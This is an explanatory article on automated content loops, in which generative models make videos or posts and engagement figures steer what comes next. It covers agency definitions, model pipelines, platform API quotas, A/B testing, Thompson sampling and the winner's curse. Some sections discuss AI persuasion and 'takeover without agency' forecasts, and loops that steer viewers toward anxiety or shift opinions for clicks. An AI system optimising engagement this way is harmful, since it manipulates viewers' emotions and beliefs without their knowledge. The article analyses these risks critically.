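# Automated content loops: generative models chained to online platforms and steered by engagement

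## What is an automated content loop, and when does it behave like an agent?

An automated content loop is a system in which generative models make content, software publishes it, and data on the audience's response helps determine what the system makes next. Such a loop can run a channel of short videos, a stream of advertisements or a series of written guides. Operators can rent most of the components separately, and feeding the response data back into production makes them a loop.

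A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video when given a description. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, for instance to upload a video or fetch its view count. The orchestrator is the program, or sometimes the language model, that calls the other models and tools in order and passes results between them. An engagement metric is a count or rate of audience actions, such as clicking, sharing, commenting or watching to the end. Click-through rate, one of the most common, is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the platform showed the item.

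Content farms were mass-producing content for traffic before generative models existed. *After One-Click Video* (2026), by a team with more than ten years in professional short video, describes farms that chose topics by advertising price and wrote cheaply from templates over a decade ago. The recent change is in speed. The team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video built on motion graphics. Now a language model writes the program that draws each frame, a person checks every video, and the team makes three to five a day. At that speed, an operator can publish several versions of an item and drop the weaker ones.

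### One turn of the loop

The smallest loop needs little more than one model and a stored one-sentence instruction. Suppose a program runs a channel of short gardening videos. On Monday the orchestrator instructs a language model to write one script that opens with a question and another that opens with a warning. Other software turns the scripts into videos and uploads them through the platform's API. On Tuesday the orchestrator requests the figures. The platform has shown each video 1,000 times. The video that opens with a question got 40 clicks, a click-through rate of 4 per cent, and the one that opens with a warning got 60, or 6 per cent. The program keeps "open with a warning" as its stored instruction, adds a new variant to test against it, and starts again.

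The program compares two numbers and can change a line of text based on the result. It contains no theory of why warnings work. After some weeks the channel may consist largely of warnings, although nobody asked for that. The numbers also depend on the platform's recommender, the system that selects which users see which video, so a click count can't show whether a rise in clicks reflects the viewers' tastes or the recommender's choice of viewers.

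### Where the figures go

People use "automated content" for three arrangements that differ in how they use audience figures. A pipeline doesn't use them. It may chain five models and publish a hundred videos a day, but it keeps making the same kind of video however the audience responds. In a human-steered loop, a person reads the figures and changes the instructions. In a self-adjusting loop, software changes the instructions, and some advertising systems also retrain the model on clicks.

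Working systems mix human and automated decisions. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that published 26 multi-page guides to AI tools between March and July 2026. The operator estimated spending about an hour and a half per week on it. A person picks the topic and approves the outline and the finished bundle. Twice a week, without human involvement, an analysis step scores each post (reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares) and rewrites a strategy file. Every later run must start by reading this file, which lists rules the writing model must follow and discarded hypotheses it may not retry. The operator can override any rule, but an operator who only approves outlines sees only drafts that comply with the rules, and has to open the file to find out what the rules excluded.

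Software can also rewrite its own rules without audience feedback. *Reels-RSI* (2026) presents a system for short explainer videos in which a model revises the "director's playbook", and the revision is kept only if other runs of the model prefer the result in blind comparisons between pairs of videos. The study did not test human preferences. The system improves itself, but it is not a content loop because it receives no data on viewers' behaviour.

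### A working test of agent-likeness

Computer science has no settled definition of "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions, ranging from anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to language-model systems that plan over many steps. A useful test for content loops is whether the system acts on the world, observes the result, and changes its later actions so that some measure rises. No component has to represent that measure as a goal.

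The first two conditions are close to an old proposal by Franklin and Graesser (1996). In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they required an agent to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the third condition into an experiment, which changes the effects of a system's actions, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether it then behaves differently. A firm passes this test because it will charge a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not, since it will stay the same size if the pipe widens.

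Kenton and colleagues also describe a system that pursues a goal neither of its parts pursues. In an actor-critic system, a standard design for learning from reward, the actor chooses an action *A* and the critic estimates the reward to come, *Q(A)*. The actor maximises *Q(A)*. The critic maximises −(*R* − *Q(A)*)², where *R* is the actual reward, so it does best when its estimate is exactly right, whatever the reward's size. Neither objective is to make *R* large, but together they push *R* up, because the actor picks the action the critic rates highest and the critic's ratings track the reward.

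The gardening channel has the same structure but simpler parts: a language model that completes whatever instruction it is given, a script that fetches click counts, and a rule that keeps whichever instruction got more clicks. The rule is the closest thing the system has to a goal, and it contains nothing about videos or viewers.

#### Four cases

Whether a thermostat, the traditional hard case, is an agent depends on what counts as changing one's acts. It switches the heater on and off in response to the room, which keeps the temperature near its setting, and Franklin and Graesser accept it as an agent of the lowest grade. But its switching rule never changes. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still run it in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat alone is an agent. (They do count a thermostat together with its designers as one, since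 the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that would be an agent on either reading. It starts by switching at random, receives reward for the right temperature, and converges on a sensible rule over many trials. The stricter reading, which requires the rule itself to change, is more useful for content loops.

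A script that posts one generated video every morning is not an agent on any reading of the term, because it receives no feedback on what it posts. It resembles the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser use as their example of a program that is not an agent. The payroll program's output does not normally affect its later input, and it does nothing between runs.

An editor who tries two headlines and keeps the one with more clicks easily passes the test for agency, but deciding where to draw the system's boundary is harder. The editor and the testing software adapt as a combined system, although the software alone may only split the traffic and report the results. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every finding of agency depends on such choices, starting with the boundary. The choice matters because a boundary drawn tightly around the software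 excludes the operator.

The guide-writing system of Hernandez and colleagues behaves like an agent under the strict reading, because it changed its policy when the measured effect of its actions changed. One of its early defaults favoured openings that told a story about the creator. When these openings ranked last in a later batch of figures, the analysis step withdrew the rule and recorded the withdrawal so that later runs could not reinstate it unnoticed.

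Passing does not guarantee success. The mean score per post fell by about a third between the first and second periods of analysis, from 447.5 over 16 posts to 300.9 over 20, and the data do not show whether platform reach, audience fatigue or choice of topic was responsible. The score is also peculiar because comments count triple and readers had to comment a keyword to receive a guide.

### Does this make agents too cheap?

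Franklin and Graesser conceded that their own definition of an agent is too broad to be useful. Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that any system with outputs can be described as having goals. By that standard, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an agent, and that a thermostat merely reacts because it lacks the internal dynamics to evaluate alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise classes the thermostat as a delegated system rather than an agent. A critic of this kind could say that a rule for keeping the larger of two numbers is no more an agent than a thermostat is, even if it has a wider range of outputs.

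Some people object to calling software an agent on moral grounds, because it draws attention away from the people behind it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) reply that whether software has agency is a separate question from who is responsible for it. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and similarly, calling software an agent doesn't reduce its makers' responsibility.

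The better reply to the objection that the label "agent" applies too easily is to ask how flexibly a system steers, and towards what, instead of whether it is an agent. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after disturbances. The definition doesn't require a separate agent inside the system. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, and it qualifies more strongly when combined with a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. Flint calls this property robustness. Another property, retargetability, is how easily a very small change gives the system a different target.

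On these scales, a self-adjusting content loop ranks well above the ball. It can adapt to a change of fashion or a new recommender, though slowly, but it stops if the platform withdraws API access. It is also easy to retarget. If an operator sets the weight on comments to zero, the loop begins to select for something else. A thermostat can be retargeted too, by its dial, but the difference in range between the two systems is a better answer to the critic than any definition. A thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, while a content loop can vary anything that a language model can put into words.

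Chan and colleagues propose four signs of increasing agency, and a content loop shows some more than others. It pursues a numerical goal, such as clicks, and nobody specifies how it should reach that goal. Its impact is direct unless a person approves each item. A loop that only compares last week's posts does almost no long-term planning, which is the fourth sign.

It is harder to see which outcomes a loop steers towards, because it may affect many things that its metric does not measure. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, in the hope of removing any incentive to shift the user's opinions. They point out that this may fail if the user model was built from past click data. If people's opinions responded differently to content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations.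 The recommender would therefore be influencing opinion in a goal-directed way.

The same reasoning applies to a content loop whose videos make viewers anxious. The anxiety is a side effect if the loop would have published the same videos had they made nobody anxious. But if anxious viewers click more, and the loop would switch to other videos if they no longer did, then it steers towards anxiety, even though its code contains no reference to anxiety.

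### The early forum arguments

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) was an early discussion of the idea that influence at scale might not need general intelligence. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and its subtitle raised the possibility of "AI takeover without AGI or agency" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The post listed six kinds of tool, of which "analyzers" are the closest to a content loop. They use focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests (in which comparable groups see different versions) to shape messages, and Kokotajlo expected them to guide the creation of many more types of content. Another kind, "feeders", selects what people see.

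Kokotajlo reasoned that persuasion does not require general intelligence, that language models had made it easy to measure subtle things such as a user's ideology, and that the new tools would get feedback far faster than earlier propagandists had. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual, defences to improve as well, and society's collective reasoning to deteriorate, though not massively. Even small gains, such as a 10 per cent higher rate of replication for a message, would matter, and ideologies with the best tools would become harder to dislodge. Kokotajlo gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

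*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) put the argument in machine-learning terms. Engagement and persuasion are well suited to training by trial and error because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a report of the listener's opinion. One objection is that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people, since the easily manipulated would have fared badly. Another is that what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe or do later.

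Barnes defined "highly competent persuasion" as a system's ability to make about half its listeners trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after being warned that it may lie. Barnes estimated a 15 per cent chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes also gave 30 per cent each to companions and assistants with a strong hold on their users' views, and called all these numbers "very made-up". The central scenario for five years ahead, about 2026, was less dramatic. Assistants shaped by user feedback would learn to supply compelling arguments for what the user already believed and straw-man versions of opposing arguments.

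Most of this concerns conversation with chatbots, but a reply posted under *Risks from AI persuasion* predicted that ordinary media made with the AI tools of 2025 would shift opinion twice as much per hour of viewing as media from 2020.

A later forum prediction described the content loop explicitly. A platform would connect a video or music generator to an optimiser that adjusts the generator's inputs. Some inputs would be easy to interpret, such as colour saturation or cuteness, while others would be opaque numbers inside the model. Whenever a test showed that an adjustment raised engagement, the system would keep it and begin the next test. Separate optimisers would serve separate groups, such as American girls aged 16 to 18, and eventually single users if content became cheap enough. The precedent was the YouTube thumbnail, which years of testing had filled with staring, open-mouthed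 faces.

This last forecast requires only that people watch more, so it can come true without anyone changing their mind. The dangers Kokotajlo and Barnes had in mind depend on lasting changes in belief, which clicks and watch time don't measure.

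## How are text, image, audio and video models chained and connected to a platform?

The orchestrator makes each of the gardening videos described above with a language model, an image model, a video model and a speech model. These models cannot read each other's internal states, so the orchestrator passes files between them, most of them text. The table follows one video, about why tomato leaves curl, from the choice of topic to the record that later connects the video with its audience figures.

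| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Topic choice | Recent questions from gardeners and a list of past videos | One topic: curling tomato leaves |
| Script | The topic and some source material | About 150 words of narration |
| Storyboard | The script | A numbered list of shots, each with its setting, people, objects and line of narration |
| Images | The description of one shot | A still picture that fixes how the shot looks |
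| Clips | The still and a description of the movement | A few seconds of video |
| Voice and music | The narration and a description of the mood | Sound files |
| Assembly | Clips, sound and narration text | One video file with captions |
| Checks | The video and the original brief | Approval, or a list of shots to redo |
| Publication | The video, a title and settings | The platform's identifier for the post |

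### Why the link is usually text

A language model can pass instructions to image and video models in words, because developers train those models on pictures and clips with written descriptions. Its internal state would be useless to them, because it is a long list of numbers whose meaning depends on the language model's own training. The orchestrator usually requires the words in labelled fields, so that ordinary software can send the setting of shot 4 to the image model, or stop if that field is empty. In *VideoMemory* (2026), a language model turns a synopsis into a list of shots, and each entry must state what happens, where, who appears and with which props. Later steps can then handle one shot at a time, and the orchestrator can redo a bad shot without redoing the others.

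Text can also represent existing footage. *Clips2Story* (2026) describes each clip in a library by its transcript, a caption, its background and the people and things in it. A language model builds a story from these descriptions by listing the clips' identifiers in order. Anything the descriptions leave out, such as a shaky camera, cannot affect which clips the model chooses.

Some details can be lost when one model describes them to another in text. An image model prompted eight times with "a woman in her sixties with a straw hat" may draw eight different women. *Co-Director* (2026) therefore generates a still first frame for each scene and makes the video from that, since a character's appearance tends to drift when video is generated directly from text. It produces the voiceover and music for the whole video at once instead of scene by scene. *MUSE* (2026) sets each character's voice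 at the start from a list of traits, then chooses for each shot whether to generate the video from text or from a picture.

*PaperTok* (2026) turns research papers into short videos. After the user picks an opening and edits the script, one language model call splits the edited text into scenes again, and another writes a visual description of each scene. Clips take time to generate and several may be in progress at once, so the software gives each request a job identifier and uses it to match the finished clip to its scene. The assembly step prints the narration on screen as captions.

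Audience data can influence a pipeline's output before the pipeline has published anything. *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026) expands a single sentence into a short drama using 1,102 high-performing scripts, which the system breaks into 16,311 small units tagged with features such as the opening action and the closing hook. Viewers of earlier dramas therefore influence what such a pipeline writes, even though it gets no figures back from its own viewers.

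### Models that build the chain themselves

Engineers fixed the order of steps in the systems above. *StudioBench* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose it. The study gave seven general-purpose models 33 tools for generating, editing and inspecting material, with no template, and asked each model for 160 videos of one to three minutes. All seven built chains much like the one in the table. Depending on the model, 70 to 97 per cent of finished runs made stills before video, and 83 to 97 per cent reviewed the generated clips. The models differed more in how they planned. Three wrote a full script first in at least 86 per cent of runs, while another three did so in 20 per cent or fewer and mostly planned as they went.

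The median run took 121 tool calls. For a typical video, the language model cost $0.75 with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and $8.80 with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest. These figures exclude the video generator. The average film met 98 per cent of the requirements in its brief, but characters changed appearance in 19 per cent of films, and sound and picture were out of sync in 33 per cent.

When a tool reported an error, the models recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They were much worse at noticing faults that produced no error message. Six films came out silent, and in the four that Xu and colleagues traced, the last mixing step had set the volume to zero. The checks that followed only sampled frames or confirmed that the file existed. Silent films were rare, but such a fault could mislead a content loop. If nobody watches the video before it is published, the fault may lower its click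 or completion rate, and the software may drop a good topic because the sound failed.

### Critics made of simulated viewers

A pipeline can have another model criticise its output before release. The critic in *MUSE* examines each picture and sound file separately, then checks whether they fit together. It might report that a voice is too energetic for the character's face.

*Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises videos using feedback from a simulated audience. The system divides a human-written script into eight-second clips, draws stills and generates the video between them. To create each simulated viewer, a language model reads 30 comments by a single YouTube user and writes a profile of that person's humour, interests and habits of thought, then criticises and rewrites the profile in two further calls. The system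 creates simulated film critics from published reviews in the same way. The simulated audience responds to the stills or the finished clips, and another model sorts the complaints by urgency and revises the instructions for the next version.

For two one-minute videos, the team used 20 simulated film critics and 30 simulated ordinary viewers over five rounds, without a person directing each round. One complaint was that nobody uses a phone's flashlight to look at a map in a brightly lit subway station, and the light disappeared from later versions. The critics objected more to predictable plots, while the ordinary viewers objected more to visible mistakes.

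There is little evidence that simulated viewers improve a video. High-school students used the system to make a ten-minute film, and 20 people at a local screening rated the refined version 4.1 out of 5 on average and the unrefined version 2.4. However, the students chose which criticisms to accept and directed the revisions themselves, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the simulated viewers. Without human supervision, refinement often removed old faults but introduced new ones.

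Savytski and colleagues also warn that the method could produce videos engineered to provoke specific reactions, but they did not test this risk. In a content loop, simulated viewers would eliminate some versions before any person saw them, so engagement figures from real viewers would cover only the versions that had passed the simulation.

### What disappears between models

Each handover can lose information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured this loss with a version of the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and marked 26 items in it, including names, sums, quotations and hedges. They gave the article to a language model and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains.

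On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34 per cent) survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so a councillor's warning that the budget was likely to increase could lose the word "likely" almost at once. The texts also converged on a moderate level of confidence. Ten passages about artificial sweeteners started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point assertiveness scale, and all ended close to 4.4.

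When a text presented four political arguments side by side, the chains also kept about 25 per cent of the content of the strong arguments but only 14 per cent of the weak ones. "Strong" meant the kind of argument that earlier research had found persuasive to people. Neither political side had a consistent advantage.

Human readers then answered factual questions about the texts. Those who read the original article got 81 per cent right, while those who read the text from the end of the chain got 42 per cent right. Yet people who read the processed sweetener passages found them more credible than readers of the originals found theirs.

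A real pipeline has far fewer than 100 handovers, and many of its steps add detail, whereas here the researchers asked the model for a selection. All the chains also used a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The result about hedges is the most relevant to short chains because the damage begins at the first step. A single instruction can also matter more than the number of steps. Social media posts that began anxious still read as anxious in 96 per cent of chains after 100 handovers. When the researchers asked the model to pass the text on to a human reader, the figure fell to 27 per cent, and most of the rest turned hopeful.

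One precaution is to give later steps the original source as well as the previous model's output. Savytski and colleagues do this in their unattended mode, where each revision of the instructions must stay faithful to the original script.

### The AI Factory

The guide-writing system of Hernandez and colleagues, which they call an AI Factory, takes the stricter precaution of checking claims against official documents. It uses video only as a source, but it is a useful case because it ran for five months with a real audience and its makers published the design and the figures.

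The chain has four kinds of step. Scripts handle tasks that need no judgement, such as scanning channels and publishing pages. Model calls with a fixed rubric make narrow judgements, such as scoring a topic. In the open-ended agent phases, a model researches, outlines and writes. At the human gates, the operator chooses the topic and gives two approvals, as described earlier. Hernandez and colleagues assign each task to the cheapest kind of step that can do it. Scripts also make the system easier to audit, because they behave the same way on every run.

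Topic choice shows how the kinds fit together. Scripts scan 11 YouTube channels and eight Reddit forums, and the system groups what they find into topics. Each topic then gets a score:

0.4 × current interest + 0.3 × available documentation + 0.3 × depth of sources

If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a craze rated 1 for interest but 0.2 on the other two parts gets 0.52 overall. A steadier topic rated 0.5 for interest and 0.9 on the other two gets 0.74, so it ranks higher. A separate filter rejects any topic that can't fill a whole guide, however popular it is. The scan also stops if fewer than five channels return results. Hernandez and colleagues added this rule after an earlier run fell back on a web search, missed a relevant topic and still produced a briefing that looked authoritative.

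The research phase separates what the audience wants to know from which facts the guide may include. The system uses videos and forum threads to identify topics, common confusions and the audience's vocabulary. Every factual claim must rest on official documentation, so if a fact appears only in a video, the system must find it in an official source or leave it out. It is reasonable to expect this separation to reduce factual errors, but Hernandez and colleagues did not measure them.

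Readers comment a keyword to receive a guide. Each guide has its own keyword, apart from a few deliberate reuses, so comments can be matched to guides. The system registered 3,014 such comments over the five months. A scraper, a program that reads figures off web pages, collects the reactions, comments and shares that feed the strategy file.

The best-known entry in that file is about posts with contrarian openings, which averaged 817 points in the first period of analysis, 1.83 times the average for all posts. The style became the default. It was still the strongest style in the second period, but its average fell to 387.5, about 1.29 times the average for that period. Each period had so few posts that chance may explain part of the fall.

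The preference for stories about the creator was withdrawn because of figures from the second period. Posts that opened with the reader averaged 340.5 and those that opened with the tool averaged 317.0, while the four that opened with the creator averaged 189.5. The file now requires the first sentence to be about the reader or the tool. Posts on recently repeated topics also did worse than the rest, at 230.4 against 346.2.

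The operator's estimate of an hour and a half a week assumes three guides a week, but 26 guides in five months is little more than one a week, though about 15 more may have gone unregistered. In a later deployment in October 2026, six guides cost an average of $1.35 each in model use and source retrieval. None of these figures measures learning, because the system can record that someone asked for a guide but has no data on whether that person finished it or could do what it taught. The score is also a narrow measure of interest, since its correlation with the number of comments was 0.999.

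### What the platforms' APIs allow

Official APIs let approved software publish posts and retrieve engagement figures without a scraper. In TikTok's *Direct Post*, which is typical, the software requests the creator's current settings, opens a post request and sends the video. The orchestrator can then store the post's platform identifier with the topic, opening and voice used to make it, and later use the identifier to request the post's figures. Without a record of those choices, the orchestrator could identify a successful video but not which instruction to keep.

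Platforms review software before letting it publish freely. If a YouTube project is unverified and was created after 28 July 2020, Google keeps its videos private until the project passes an audit. TikTok applies a similar restriction to unaudited software. Meta announced in *Introducing Instagram Content Publishing API* (2021) that outside software could publish to Instagram. It required developers to apply through its App Review process and limited each business account to 25 posts a day by this route, a limit it has since changed.

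Platforms limit how many posts software can make, though some limits are generous. By default, Google allows a YouTube project 100 uploads a day. Until December 2025, an upload used about 1,600 of a project's 10,000 daily quota units, so a project could make only six a day. A developer who wants more must pass an audit, and Google's *Quota and Compliance Audits* also provides for periodic re-audits. TikTok typically allows each creator account about 15 posts a day across all the software that posts to the account.

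Meta limits each Threads profile to 250 posts in 24 hours. It also allows 4,800 API calls for each time the account's content appeared on someone's screen that day, counting at least ten appearances even if there were fewer. An account whose content is seen more can therefore make more calls. On Instagram, an orchestrator can use an API call to check how much of the publishing allowance an account has used and slow down before it reaches the limit.

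A loop can read statistics more often than it can publish. In June 2026 Google added a way to fetch statistics for a list of videos in one request, with a default allowance of 10,000 requests a day. Google can also change what the statistics measure. In August 2026 it announced that YouTube would count a public view for every format as soon as a video begins to play, including when it plays automatically. A loop that compared long videos from before and after the change could record an improvement that came only from the new definition. The definition of "engaged views" stays the same and requires the viewer to click or keep watching past the first frame.

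Platforms also limit what software may do with the figures. Since 2017 Google has barred developers from using YouTube API data to create new metrics. Under policies added in May 2026, audited developers who use the data for analytics can apply for permission to create custom scores. A weighted score like the AI Factory's would seem to need that permission if it used YouTube data.

TikTok's rules are the least compatible with an unattended loop. Its *Content Sharing Guidelines* require software to show the user a preview, let the user edit any preset text, and wait for express consent before sending the video. They also exclude tools that only upload to accounts that the developer or their team manages. The guidelines therefore don't permit an operator to run a single channel without looking at each post, whether or not TikTok enforces this.

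Consumer agents let people assemble a loop without building a pipeline. These agents act through accounts that the user has connected. If those include a video generator and a social media account, the user could ask the agent to make a clip, post it, check the response the next day and try something different. The agent would then orchestrate the loop, and the user might never see the storyboard, the job identifiers or the quota.

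## How do audience metrics decide what is made next?

Once the orchestrator can match each post to its figures, it needs a rule for turning those figures into decisions. The simplest rules don't change the models' weights, the numbers set by training. Software can compare versions in a test, pick the best of many candidates, gradually show the better performers more often, or put the results into the next prompt. Most viewers never click, so a click rate measured on a small audience is noisy, and each method must allow for that.

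### A/B tests and the data they need

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns viewers to one of two versions during the same period and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two audiences alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. The gardening channel's comparison of two videos was not a true A/B test, because the recommender chose who saw each video. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a true one that creators can run. YouTube shows up to three titles or thumbnails to different viewers at the same time, for up to two weeks, and picks the winner by watch time instead of clicks. The test isn't available for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos.

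The number of showings a test needs depends mainly on how small a difference it has to detect. By convention, testers accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). If the click rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

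showings. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Click rates to tell apart | Showings needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | about 1,100 |
| 4% and 6% | about 1,900 |
| 2% and 2.5% | about 13,800 |
| 2% and 2.02% | about 7.7 million |

The gardening channel had 1,000 showings of each video, too few to reliably detect even the large difference it seemed to find. A channel of that size can detect that one opening doubles its clicks, but it would need two weeks at 1,000 showings a day per version to tell 2 per cent from 2.5. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect the difference in the last row in a day.

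Many real improvements are as small as that. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, drew on tens of thousands of tests, many of them of changes to web pages, and put the typical gain at under 1 per cent. Small operators have some chance of learning from tests of headlines and subject lines, which can differ in effect by much more than buttons do, but they cannot detect the small gains that a platform can accumulate by the hundreds.

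### Thompson sampling

An A/B test sends half the audience to the worse version until the test ends, while a bandit algorithm starts showing the better version more often during the test. The name "bandit" comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts.

Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit method, keeps a probability distribution for each item's true click rate. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The uniform case, Beta(1, 1), treats every click rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. As *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out, each click adds 1 to *a*, and each showing without a click adds 1 to *b*. The distribution narrows as the counts grow.

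Suppose one item has 30 clicks in 1,000 showings and another has 20 in 1,000. Starting from uniform priors, the first item's click rate has the distribution Beta(31, 971), with a mean of 3.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. The second's has the distribution Beta(21, 981), with a mean of 2.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.45 points. For each new showing, the algorithm draws a random value from each distribution and shows the item with the higher draw. The first item's draw is higher by 1.0 point on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points. The average difference is 1.4 standard deviations above zero, so the first item has the higher draw about 92 per cent of the time.

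The first item thus gets roughly 92 per cent of the next showings, and the second gets the other 8 per cent. A conventional significance test on the same figures would be inconclusive, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling still favours the first item but continues to test the second. If both rates held up over 10,000 showings each, the weaker item would get almost no further showings.

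A greedy rule, which always shows the item with the best results so far, can permanently drop a good item after an unlucky start. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling chooses among three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It keeps testing the third option because that option might be the best, and almost never chooses the second, which has almost no chance of being the best.

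The uniform prior describes click rates poorly, though. It gives a new item an expected rate of 50 per cent, so the item's first draw exceeds 3 per cent 97 times in 100. After 100 showings without a click, a draw still exceeds 3 per cent about 5 times in 100. With many new items and little traffic, most of a loop's showings can go to testing items that turn out to have ordinary click rates.

### Best-of-n and the winner's curse

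Text is cheap to generate, so an operator can produce *n* candidates with a model, score them all and publish only the best. The scores may come from a short live test or from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two items an audience will prefer. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes an early system of this kind for email subject lines. ChatGPT wrote one line, a rule-based program supplied another, and a reward model chose between them. The reward model was also meant to filter out lines that looked like spam or clickbait.

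Choosing the candidate with the highest score partly selects for luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If 100 candidates have true click rates that average 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each is shown about 1,080 times, chance accounts for about three quarters of the variance in their measured click rates. Only a quarter comes from differences in the true rates.

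The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores here have four times the variance of true quality, and so twice the standard deviation. The winner's score is therefore about 5 standard deviations of true quality above average, which is a click rate of 4.5 per cent. Only a quarter of that advantage is real, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.25 standard deviations above average, or a click rate of just under 3.4 per cent. Without noise, the test would have picked an item 2.5 standard deviations above average, with a rate of 3.75 per cent. Noise therefore inflates the winner's score and also leads to a worse choice of winner.

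Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues re-examined a published example of the winner's curse. A test with 919 visits had found that rounding the corners of buttons raised click-through rates by 55 per cent. They ran three new tests, each with about 2 million users or more, and found gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them statistically significant. The original test was so small that only a greatly exaggerated effect could have reached significance. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) describe a landing page that appeared to raise conversions by 337 per cent, based on 15 conversions among 157 visitors. They estimate a 63 per cent chance that such a result was a false positive, even on generous assumptions about how often new designs work.

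The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what earlier experiments make plausible. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) develops a version for company A/B tests and notes that the bias grows with noisier data and with a stricter threshold for declaring a winner. In the example above, shrinkage would keep a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage but leave the candidates in the same order, because all were shown the same number of times. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing a version from forecasting how well it will perform, and the exaggeration matters mainly for the forecast.

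A content loop implicitly makes such a forecast whenever it stores a winner's score as the standard for later items. If the winner's recorded rate is 4.5 per cent, a new item with a true rate of 3.6 per cent looks like a failure, even though the winner's own true rate is lower. The winning style's figures will usually fall when it is used again, as they did for the contrarian openings in the AI Factory's strategy file, and the software may look for a cause where there is none.

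### Putting results into the next prompt

A bandit algorithm can only choose among items that already exist. To create better ones without retraining the writing model, a loop can show it past results, either as scored examples or as rules drawn from those results. *TextBO* (2025) treats advertising as a search through possible prompts, in which each round of tests guides the next revision.

Examples in a prompt teach a model little about an audience. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked models which of two headlines had the higher click rate, using pairs that had clearly differed in past tests by Upworthy, an American publisher. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also saw the ten most similar pairs with their answers, scored 71.2 per cent. A far smaller model trained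 on the clicks reached 86.5 per cent. One of the smaller prompted models preferred headlines with question marks, although these had lowered clicks.

Language models also have weaknesses at choosing what to test next. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models could be prompted to explore but struggled to distinguish options with similar payoffs. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had descriptive names. This helped when the names hinted at the right answer but did severe damage when they were misleading. A model that expects "heart-warming rescue story" to do well may stop testing "soil acidity chart" too early, regardless of how many clicks each gets. It is safer to have the language model write the candidates and a statistical rule decide how often each is shown.

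### LOLA: a language model's guess as a head start

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) combined the two. It used 17,681 tests from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of the publisher's headline tests from 2013 to 2015. These tests covered 77,245 headlines, 277 million showings and 3.7 million clicks.

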